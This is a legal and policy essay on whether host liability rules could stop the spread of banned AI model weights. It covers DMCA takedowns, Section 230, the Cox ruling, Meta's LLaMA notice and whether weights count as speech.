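# Internet Host Liability as a Means of Stopping the Distribution of AI Model Weights

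## What are model weights, and who keeps them available online?

Internet host liability law determines when a company is legally responsible for files that other people store on its servers or send through its network. Lawmakers developed it to deal with defamatory posts, pirated films and criminal images. AI developers have since begun to publish whole models for anyone to download, and some policy writers now want to use the same law to stop the spread of models that governments consider too dangerous to release.

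An AI model spreads through copies of its weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training. A large model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open models, treats the weights as the record of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, a short program to carry out the arithmetic and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking permission. They don't need the training data or the thousands of chips used to train it.

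Many commercial models stay on their developer's servers, where customers can query them but can't download the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for free download. Meta has done this with its Llama models, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done it with R1 and Qwen respectively. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, its first such release since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

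Open release has benefits that anyone considering a ban would have to weigh. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to keep only the most capable models closed, lists private use on one's own machines, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, reproducible research and independent auditing. Developers that have released one model's weights can also decide to withhold the next model's. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Alibaba had unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, a month after China's commerce ministry proposed limits on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

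### Why nobody can recall a copy

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because it controlled the servers that held the weights.

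A developer that has published its weights cannot limit how often people use a downloaded copy, watch for abuse, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw access. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and people with enough motivation can still get a model that its host has deleted if someone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Developers can embed a hidden signal in a model to trace copies and altered versions to their source, but tracing a copy does not delete it. Such signals are also harder to sustain in open models than in closed ones, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

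So hosts could never make published weights disappear by refusing to carry them. At best, they could make the weights harder to find and slower to obtain, and reduce the number of people who try to get them.

### The companies behind one download

The weights of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, total 131 gigabytes in 30 files. Most people would look for them on Hugging Face, a US and French company that runs a model repository, a website where users upload and download models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) classes such sites as a new form of user-generated content platform, related to the code-sharing site GitHub but with tools for running the models as well. Other repositories include Civitai, for image models. Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, counted more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models on it, according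 to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia "a fundamental distribution point for AI", two people familiar with the inquiry told Reuters, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face*.

Downloading a model from Hugging Face usually involves several companies. The user's computer first gets the numeric address of huggingface.co from a domain name resolver, a directory server that the user's internet access provider often runs. The access provider then carries the request to Hugging Face, whose servers check whether the user may see the model and reply with a description of it and directions to the files. The weights usually come from elsewhere. The address of any file above a few megabytes can lead to Amazon's CloudFront, according to notes in Hugging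 Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*.

CloudFront is a content delivery network (CDN), a large set of servers that keep temporary copies of files close to the people who want them. It copies the files from cloud storage, which Hugging Face also rents from Amazon. According to *Rearchitecting Hugging Face Uploads and Downloads* (Hugging Face, 2024), users' uploads went into Amazon storage in a single region of the eastern United States, and CloudFront served the downloads from more than 400 locations around the world.

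Hugging Face was then adding a step in which its software cuts files into chunks. A separate Hugging Face server sends the user's program a list of the chunks that make up each file, and the program fetches them through the CDN and reassembles the file. The CDN operator may handle only fragments and have little idea which model they belong to, which matters for any law under which liability depends on what a company knows.

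By July 2026, downloads could take more routes. In *Download via Xet*, a thread on Hugging Face's user forum, a person in Germany wrote that their firewall allowed only huggingface.co, while the downloads were going to other addresses. Another user replied with Hugging Face's official list of nine host names. Two of these contain "aws" and "gcp", the usual abbreviations for Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Google probably delivers some of the traffic too. The user added that when only the main site is allowed, a model's description can load while the weights time out. A blocking order would deliberately produce the same effect. The thread also shows that a download never starts if the resolver gives no address, and that the connection hangs if a network operator blocks the address.

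Lawyers call all these companies intermediaries, since they store or carry material that belongs to others. A host is an intermediary that stores material at a user's request. Hugging Face is clearly a host, and so is Amazon, though Amazon's customer is Hugging Face and not the person who uploaded the model. The CDN, the resolver and the access provider are involved more briefly, and the law often treats them more leniently. None of the five is involved after the last chunk reaches the user's disk.

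Repositories also hold derivative models, which users make by altering someone else's weights and then upload under new names. A user can train a model further on new data, merge it with another, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Most of this is ordinary tinkering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, pointed to numerous open models that people had tuned specifically to do harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. A ban that named only the developer's original files would not cover these models.

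### A compute limit, and the models already above it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. An estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each completes per second and by the running time in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), perform 10^26 operations. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on that figure. Such limits appeal to regulators because they can, in principle, count chips and running time before a model exists, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

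A ceiling of this kind limits future training but does not affect models already trained and published. If negotiators set it higher than anything yet released, no published model will exceed it until someone breaks the rule or leaks stolen weights. If they set it low, in the hope of halting progress near or below today's level, some models that were lawful when released will exceed it and still be available to download.

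Those models would also matter because people could train them further. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a published model took 3 × 10^25 to train. Someone could download it, train it for another 10^24, well within the limit, and end up with a better model than any lawful run from scratch could produce. States could close part of this gap by counting the original model's compute towards the total, and they could also forbid distribution of the original.

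A treaty could outlaw the distribution of weights that came from training above the limit ("banned weights"). No such treaty is in force, although drafts exist. Its parties could hardly pursue everyone who downloads a file, so they would hold intermediaries liable instead. Would the repository, the cloud provider, the CDN, the resolver's operator and the access provider then refuse to handle banned weights?

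A writer in Tech Policy Press thinks that at least a national ban would work. The writer argues that people who want a dangerous open model must download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. The argument is stronger for running a large model, which takes expensive hardware that few people own, than for obtaining one. A ban of this kind would not reach a copy on a private disk or on a server in a country that has not signed on.

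In July 2026, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reported that one option US officials had explored was an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, raised the standard worry that too much legal risk would scare off the big cloud companies and "just drive startups to sketchier providers." Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, with more than 230 other companies and organizations, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to a September essay in Lawfare. Microsoft owns GitHub and runs one of the largest clouds, and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, so the signatories included companies that would have to refuse to host models under such restrictions. By November, officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese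 AI companies and were discussing a rule that would only require US firms to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### Four rules a state can apply to a host

A host's response to banned weights would depend heavily on which liability rule it faced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group that campaigns for civil liberties online, arranged these rules on a scale from strict liability to total immunity. Four positions on that scale matter most here.

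| Rule | When the host becomes liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Never, for what its users upload | Section 230, the US statute under which a website owes nothing for a user's defamatory post |
| Immunity that ends with knowledge or notice | When it learns of unlawful material, often through a complaint, and leaves it up | Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on copyright takedowns |
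| Direct duty to obey removal orders | When a court or other authority orders removal and the host does not comply | Chile, where a host must restrict material only on such an order |
| Strict liability | As soon as the material is on its servers, whatever it knew | A hypothetical fine for each banned file, even one that the uploader disguised |

The Chilean example comes from the Manila Principles' *General questions about intermediary liability*, a guide to standards that EFF and other campaign groups drew up. Even Section 230, a full-immunity rule, does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. EFF also describes a fault-based rule, which falls between notice and strict liability. A host must take reasonable care, for instance by keeping certain material from reappearing, and is liable if it does not.

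In practice, these approaches differ in who has to find the file. Under full immunity, nobody has to, and a host risks nothing by keeping banned weights online. Where a host loses immunity once it is notified, outsiders do the searching and the host decides what to do with each complaint. EFF argues that such hosts tend to delete whatever anyone complains about, because that is easier than checking whether the complaint has merit. Under removal orders, the state must identify each copy and derivative on a site with millions of models, but a host that receives an order has little room to argue.

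Strict liability makes the host do all the searching for banned files. EFF objects because it expects this to lead to general monitoring and the removal of much lawful material. A supporter of the ban would welcome such caution, because a host that fears a fine for every file it misses will delete doubtful models without being told to. This would hurt people who upload lawful models that resemble banned ones. EFF bases its prediction on hosts' incentives and offers no measurements of how far hosts actually behave this way.

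Liability can also take the form of a court order. EFF distinguishes damages, which a court awards to a victim, from injunctions, which order a company to do something or stop doing it. A host can be protected from damages and still face an injunction.

Countries rarely apply one host liability rule to all content. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, found in 2021 that a number of countries mix several approaches, and that some have separate laws for particular kinds of content, such as violent or sexual material. The United States gives websites near-total immunity for defamation but applies a notice-based rule to copyright. The rule for a file of model weights therefore depends on what kind of legal wrong the file is alleged to involve. Gorwa and Veale thought models fit the existing categories badly, because a model can contain unlawful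 content, such as text it has memorized, and is also a tool that people can use in unforeseen ways. Early in 2024 they judged that neither platform law nor AI law properly covered model repositories.

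## Can a copyright takedown notice remove model weights?

US copyright law already has a procedure for getting files removed from other people's servers, and Meta has used it over its own leaked model. The procedure is in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). At the time, rightsholders feared that easy digital copying would bring mass infringement, and internet companies feared that uncertainty about their own liability would stifle new services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

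### How notice and takedown works

Section 512 contains four safe harbors, each for a different function. A company has to qualify separately for each function it performs, so Hugging Face could rely on one safe harbor for the models it stores and another for its search results.

| Function | Who performs it in a model download | What the company must do about a notice to stay protected |
|---|---|---|
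| (a) Transmitting and routing | The access provider | Nothing |
| (b) Temporary caching | Possibly the CDN | Remove its copy, but only if the original site has already removed the material or a court has ordered it to |
| (c) Storing material for users | Hugging Face or GitHub | Remove the material quickly |
| (d) Searching and linking | A search engine or a page of links | Remove the link quickly |

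A company that fails the conditions isn't automatically liable. It loses the safe harbor and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law.

A host must name an agent to receive complaints and register that agent with the US Copyright Office. If it learns that particular material infringes, or becomes aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, it must remove the material "expeditiously", which the statute does not define. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", and apply that policy reasonably.

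Courts have interpreted these conditions in hosts' favor. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), only knowledge of specific infringing items counts, and a host's power to delete a file is not by itself control over infringement.

A rightsholder or its agent starts the procedure by sending the host a signed notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work, give the location of the allegedly infringing material and include the sender's contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and swear under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner. The oath does not cover the claim of infringement.

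The host doesn't have to judge whether the claim is right. If it removes the material in good faith and promptly tells the uploader, it isn't liable to the uploader for the removal, even if a court later finds the material lawful. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* adds a step by giving users a chance to edit out the disputed part first, unless the complaint covers their whole repository.

An uploader who disagrees can send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address, phone number and consent to be sued in a US federal court. The host passes it to the complainant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the host first hears that the complainant has sued. A model could therefore be back online in two to three weeks. An anonymous leaker is unlikely to send a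 counter-notice, but a researcher who thinks the complaint is baseless might.

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice must pay the damages it causes, including legal fees, but there is no such penalty for an honest mistake.

Hosts can keep the safe harbor without monitoring their service or looking for infringement, though they must accommodate any identification tools that rightsholders and service providers have agreed on in an open, industry-wide process. Section 512 has no "stay-down" rule requiring hosts to keep removed material from coming back, so if another user uploads a removed file at a new address, the rightsholder has to find it and send another notice. A host could choose to compare new uploads with files it has removed, but if it found a match, it would know about the infringement and have to act.

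Rightsholders can also subpoena a host to identify an uploader. They can seek an injunction even against a host that meets every condition. After weighing the burden on the host, a court can usually only order it to block particular material or close particular accounts. A court can also order an access provider to take reasonable steps to block a specific site outside the United States.

### What a notice is worth after Cox

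Ignoring notices used to be risky for any provider, because for more than 50 years lower courts had held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court changed that in March 2026 with *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices that traced illegal file sharing to its subscribers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In an earlier case, an appeals court had denied Cox the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out a repeat-infringer policy. In the music companies' case, a jury awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works.

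All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them joined an opinion by Justice Thomas that narrowed contributory liability, which is liability for helping someone else infringe. A provider now has this liability only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, for instance by marketing its service as a tool for piracy, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough to make a provider liable.

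Sony objected that this would make the safe harbor useless, since providers would no longer need protection for serving known infringers. The majority replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" and does not impose liability. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review article, supports that reading, arguing that Congress wanted a minimum level of protection while courts worked out the rules on liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. She wrote that under the new rule, an access provider could knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website holds only pirated works.

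Under the majority's reasoning, a model repository faces little risk of contributory liability. Hugging Face holds millions of models that people use lawfully, and a court could find the required intent only if Hugging Face promoted infringement.

Ochoa still expects hosts to keep honoring notices, because they face other kinds of liability that access providers mostly escape. A host stores the file and sends it out from its own servers, so it could be a direct infringer under a test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Vicarious liability, which the justices did not address, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Neither kind of liability requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbor protects a host against both. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet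 Service Providers* (2026) also advises providers to keep policies that discourage infringement. It is too early to know how far lower courts will follow the ruling. Ochoa reports that one has already found its own case different from the one the justices decided, on grounds he considers tenuous.

A host may risk little money by ignoring a takedown notice about a single leaked model. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cox faced $1 billion because its case involved thousands of songs. A model would probably count as one work, so unless the developer could prove a larger loss, the host would risk at most $150,000, a small sum for a company the size of Hugging Face.

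A host that routinely ignored notices would risk more, because it might fail the repeat-infringer condition and lose the safe harbor for everything it stores. For most hosts, removing one disputed file is a smaller loss than risking that protection, even if the complaint looks weak.

### Meta's notice over LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave access case by case, mainly to researchers. In March someone leaked the models onto a public website, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI admissibility and infringement in the two US class actions* (2024). On March 20, a firm called OpSec Online emailed GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf.

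In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. Meta identified the copyrighted work by name and by a link to its announcement, and did not list any files. It complained that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property. The repository may not have held the weights. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarizing a Business Insider report, described the material on GitHub as some of the model's specifications.

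By then GitHub users had made hundreds of copies, called forks, of the repository. OpSec's agent wrote that, judging by a sample, all or most of them infringed as much as the original. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

GitHub's response would encourage someone trying to get a model off a major site. It acted against 403 repositories after one email, and Meta did not have to prove that it owned any copyright in the model. The case also shows how broad a removal can be when a host relies on a complainant's sample of repositories.

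The owner of llama-dl could have contested the takedown by filing a counter notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts a legal action. Meta would then have had to drop the matter or defend its claim to own LLaMA in court.

Kluwer Copyright Blog reported in January 2024 that the leaked models had continued to circulate despite the notice. By then Meta had less reason to pursue the leaked copies, because it had openly released the next version, Llama 2, in the summer of 2023. Nobody knows how many people would have downloaded LLaMA from GitHub if the repositories had stayed up, so the episode is better evidence of how hosts respond than of whether takedowns reduce a model's spread.

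### Does the developer own a copyright in the weights?

If copyright doesn't cover model weights, a developer has no valid copyright claim against people who copy them. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that copyright usually doesn't cover weights.

Henderson and Lemley's main argument against copyright in model weights concerns authorship. Copyright protects work that a human created. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material if a machine determined its expressive form, and it compares a person who types a prompt to a client giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Engineers choose the data and the methods, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. They add that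 copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. A court could see weights as purely functional in this sense.

A developer's best reply is to compare weights to ordinary software. Object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is unreadable to people, yet a federal appeals court held in 1983 that copying it can infringe copyright. Downloading weights also makes an exact copy. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no such original.

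A developer could also argue that the weights are a compilation of the training data it selected. US law protects creative selection and arrangement even when the compiler doesn't own the parts. The Copyright Office applied this rule to a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures, registering the book as a whole but not the individual images. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping the web and filtering the results by machine is creative enough. They also think that even if it were, the copyright in the dataset would not extend to a model trained on it.

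Their case is weaker for developers that write some of their own training material. Models can memorize passages from their training data, and a model that memorized its developer's text would contain some human expression that the developer owned. The argument from authorship also relies on analogy, because the Copyright Office's guidance covers what models produce rather than their weights. Courts have had little chance to test the argument. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its model's terms.

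A takedown notice can still be effective despite this uncertainty. A developer that sincerely believes it owns its weights can sign one without risking a penalty, which applies only to knowing misrepresentation. The host has little reason to contest the notice. The uncertainty mostly helps an uploader who is willing to give a name and address and risk a lawsuit.

The license is a more serious obstacle. A developer that published its weights with permission to redistribute them can't honestly declare that redistribution is unauthorized, except perhaps when a user has broken the license terms. Takedown notices therefore suit leaked models much better than models their developers chose to release.

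### Could the authors of training data send notices instead?

Developers often train models on copyrighted books, pictures and songs without permission. If the weights contain copies of those works, the copyright owners could send takedown notices to any host that stores the model.

In the United States, the novelist Michael Chabon and two other writers made a version of this argument against Meta, claiming that the LLaMA models were themselves unauthorized derivative works, or adaptations, of their books. Judge Chhabria of the federal court for Northern California granted Meta's motion to dismiss in November 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

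Henderson and Lemley explain why it is hard to win a claim that a model is a derivative work. The model would have to be substantially similar to a particular original, and a file of numbers rarely resembles a novel. One book among millions may also have had almost no effect on the weights. They accept that the case is clearer when a model has memorized a particular work, but otherwise they see no settled way to identify protected material inside a model.

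If a court did accept the argument, hosts would have a much stronger financial reason to respond quickly to notices. A developer could claim damages for one model, but the owners of 10,000 memorized works could each claim for their own. At the standard maximum of $30,000 per work, the total would be $300 million.

Copyright takedown notices would often remove the wrong models. A notice could be used against a small model that had memorized one novel, but not against an enormous model trained only on licensed text. An author might also withdraw a complaint in return for payment, leaving a banned model online.

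### Why a compute ban can't use the procedure

Suppose a treaty has banned a model and a regulator finds a copy on Hugging Face. The regulator can't send a valid takedown notice, because only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send one, and training a model with too much compute doesn't infringe copyright. A regulator that falsely claimed to act for a copyright owner would be lying under penalty of perjury, and it could have to compensate the uploader.

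It could ask the developer to appoint it as an agent, as Meta used OpSec, and a government could oblige developers in its own territory to agree. This might help when thieves steal weights from a cooperative company, provided that copyright covers weights at all. It would not help against a developer that deliberately exceeded the limit and published the model, because that developer wants people to copy it and has given them permission. Models that were lawful when released under open licenses raise the same problem.

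A legislature could instead write a new law that borrows the notice procedure and lets a regulator send the notices. Henderson and Lemley also favor legislation, because they would rather have statutes than companies' private terms distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. A new law would need its own protections for hosts, since section 512 limits liability only for copyright infringement. A host that removed banned weights within an hour of a complaint could still owe whatever fine the ban imposed. Section 512's immunity for good-faith removals likewise covers only material that appears, or is claimed, to infringe copyright. If a host deleted a lawful model after mistaking it for a banned one, section 512 would not protect it from a claim by the uploader.

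## Would Section 230 or the First Amendment protect a host of banned weights?

If Congress let a regulator demand the removal of banned weights, an American host could raise Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses. Congress can amend Section 230 by passing a law, but it can't do the same to the First Amendment, which limits what any US government can stop people from publishing. A treaty couldn't override the First Amendment either, because the Supreme Court holds that treaties must comply with the Constitution.

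### How Section 230 applies to a model repository

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. To use this protection, a host has to show that it runs such a service, that someone else supplied the information, and that the claim treats the host as the publisher or speaker.

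Hugging Face could easily show that it runs an "interactive computer service" under Section 230. The term covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server, including internet access services, as well as companies whose software caches, reorganizes or translates content.

It is less certain that weights are "information", a word that Congress did not define. A file of numbers fits the ordinary meaning, but a plaintiff could argue that a model is a machine. The Ninth Circuit is considering a similar dispute about software. In November 2026 Meta, Apple and Google argued there that casino-style games are third-party content, and that Section 230 therefore protects the companies from claims that they profited illegally from the games (Atkins, 2026, *Meta, Apple, Google Fight 'Casino Games' MDL At 9th Circ*). A ruling for the companies would help model repositories, but a ruling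 against them might do repositories little harm if the judges relied on the money the companies made from the games.

The information must also come from someone else. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it counts as a content provider. A repository therefore has no protection for models it trains itself, and it might lose protection for a user's model that it has altered. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a site helps develop unlawful material if it contributes materially to what makes the material unlawful.

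That test would favor a host of banned weights. The weights would be unlawful because of the amount of computing used to train them, and a host that quantizes them or converts them to another file format does not increase that amount. A host that sells further training on the same model would be in a weaker position.

Some hosts also run models for users. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text that an AI system generates, because generating it goes beyond selecting or analyzing other people's content. His remark doesn't bind any court. Even if later judges adopt his view, a host that is liable for a model's harmful answer could still be immune for storing its weights, because the answer and the weights are separate pieces of information.

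A repository that recommends models faces a further risk, because appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own conduct, which Section 230 does not protect. The Fourth Circuit, however, rejected a claim against Meta over a mass shooter allegedly radicalized by Facebook's recommendations. A host that recommended a banned model would therefore have a better defense in the Fourth Circuit than in the Third.

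Finally, the claim must treat the host as a publisher or speaker. Courts usually regard decisions to post, keep or remove material as publishing decisions. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit even applied this to Meta's cancellation of a Canadian news site's account (Konnath, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). A claim that Hugging Face should have deleted a user's model also treats the host as a publisher.

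A plaintiff could try to avoid this by calling the model a dangerous product and the repository its supplier. Such claims have worked against features that a company built itself. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a fatal car crash that they linked to a photo filter displaying a user's speed. But a repository doesn't design the models its users upload. If a host could meet the supposed safety duty only by checking and deleting uploads, a court would probably treat the claim as a publishing claim.

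Winning such a case has become more expensive. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability and doesn't prevent a lawsuit. A company that loses a Section 230 motion in the trial court can't immediately appeal and may have to litigate the whole case first. The ruling allowed more than 3,000 suits against social media companies to proceed, according to Techdirt's *section 230*. Mike Masnick, the site's editor, argues that the threat of litigation will lead websites to remove content to avoid the cost. He doesn't measure this effect, but a repository that earns nothing from a free model would have little reason to pay lawyers to defend it.

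Section 230 also protects hosts that choose to remove weights, because a provider isn't civilly liable for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material it considers "otherwise objectionable". Unlike section 512's protection for removals, this protection isn't limited to copyright, so a host that deleted a lawful model because it sincerely thought the model was dangerous would have a good defense if the uploader sued. Lawyers could still argue over whether a removal under government orders is voluntary.

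### Why a federal crime would be different

Section 230 has several exceptions, and its effect on a ban would depend mostly on who enforced the ban and how.

| Action against the host | Does Section 230 block it? |
|---|---|
| Federal prosecution under any criminal statute | No |
| Copyright or other intellectual property claim | No |
| Claim under communications privacy law | No |
| Victim's suit, or state prosecution, for conduct that breaks specified federal sex-trafficking or prostitution laws | No |
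| Federal agency's civil fine for hosting a user's weights | Probably, unless Congress provides otherwise |
| State prosecution for hosting a user's weights | Probably |
| Private suit under state law over a user's weights | Probably |

The exception for crime is broad. Nothing in Section 230 may "impair the enforcement" of the federal laws on obscenity and child exploitation "or any other Federal criminal statute", including statutes passed after 1996. If Congress made it a crime to host banned weights, Section 230 wouldn't stop prosecutors from charging Hugging Face. Appeals courts have generally read the exception as covering only prosecutions, so a person harmed by a banned model couldn't use the new crime to sue the host for damages.

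States have much less room to act. Section 230 bars any case or liability under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it, including a criminal law. California could therefore punish a developer in the state for publishing a model, because the developer is the content provider, but it probably couldn't punish a repository for carrying the developer's file.

In 2018 Congress added a sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, which lets victims sue and lets state prosecutors bring charges when the conduct would also break federal law. Congress could take a similar approach to banned weights and give state attorneys general a role. An explicit exception for civil fines would be safest, since Section 230 has no general exception for federal regulators.

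### Could Congress repeal Section 230 first?

Section 230 was still in force in late 2026, and full repeal looked unlikely. In December 2025, Senator Lindsey Graham and nine senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). It would end Section 230 two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). A House bill would have repealed the law on December 31, 2026, but the Free Speech Coalition's tracking page, *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, listed it only as introduced.

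Senators at a Commerce Committee hearing in March 2026 seemed skeptical of fully repealing Section 230, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). The news site ArcaMax reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, feared platforms would "engage in more censorship" to protect themselves from lawsuits. Someone who wants hosts to delete banned weights might welcome that reaction, but repeal would not make hosting a model unlawful, so a plaintiff would still have to find a law that the host had broken.

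The SAFE Platforms Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and James Moylan introduced in September 2026, would require platforms to do more to stop scams, and Section 230 would not block its enforcement. Platforms could qualify for a safe harbor by meeting conditions that include reviewing reported content within 48 hours, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress do something to stop online scams?*. The bill doesn't cover model weights, but its combination of a duty, an exception to Section 230 and a safe harbor would suit a law that does. As of October 29, the bill was still in its House committee.

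The COLLUDE Act could make hosts slower to cooperate with regulators. It would remove Section 230 protection when a platform moderates content under government pressure, and let individuals sue for at least $1 million per action. The bill has exceptions for formal law enforcement requests and for national security. A host would therefore have good reason to ask for a formal order before deleting a model, since complying with an informal request could expose it to a lawsuit. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a revised version before Thanksgiving, according to the Cato Institute's *The COLLUDE Act Punishes the Victims of Jawboning*. "Jawboning" means pressing a company informally to suppress speech. The committee has also approved the JAWBONE Act, which would make officials' communications with platforms public.

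Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress starts in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats plan bills on AI companies' liability, but NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reported that binding laws could be hard to pass under President Trump, who has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI.

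### Are model weights speech?

Even if Congress removed every obstacle in Section 230, a host or uploader could still argue that banning weights violates the First Amendment. Lawyers who make this argument usually start with cases about encryption software.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper about it. Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge held that source code was speech, and argued that object code was protected language too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed about source code, reasoning that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left object code undecided. The full court then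 withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the State Department settled before the court could rule.

*Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the court considered the order content-neutral, with only an incidental effect on speech. So a host could persuade a judge that weights are speech and still have to take them down.

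The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect hosts or uploaders of weights. He reads *Bernstein* as holding only that software can be speech when people use it to communicate. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't understand a model from its billions of numbers without running it or doing sophisticated analysis. People mostly use weights to instruct a computer. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would apply to everything.

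Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which people also rarely read directly. He replies that people use data to describe the world and weights to make a machine act. Most people who download weights do want to run them, but researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and for them the file is closer to data. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes leading experts who needed months to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. The essay cites this as evidence that people can't read weights, but the experts' work also shows that people can learn something from them.

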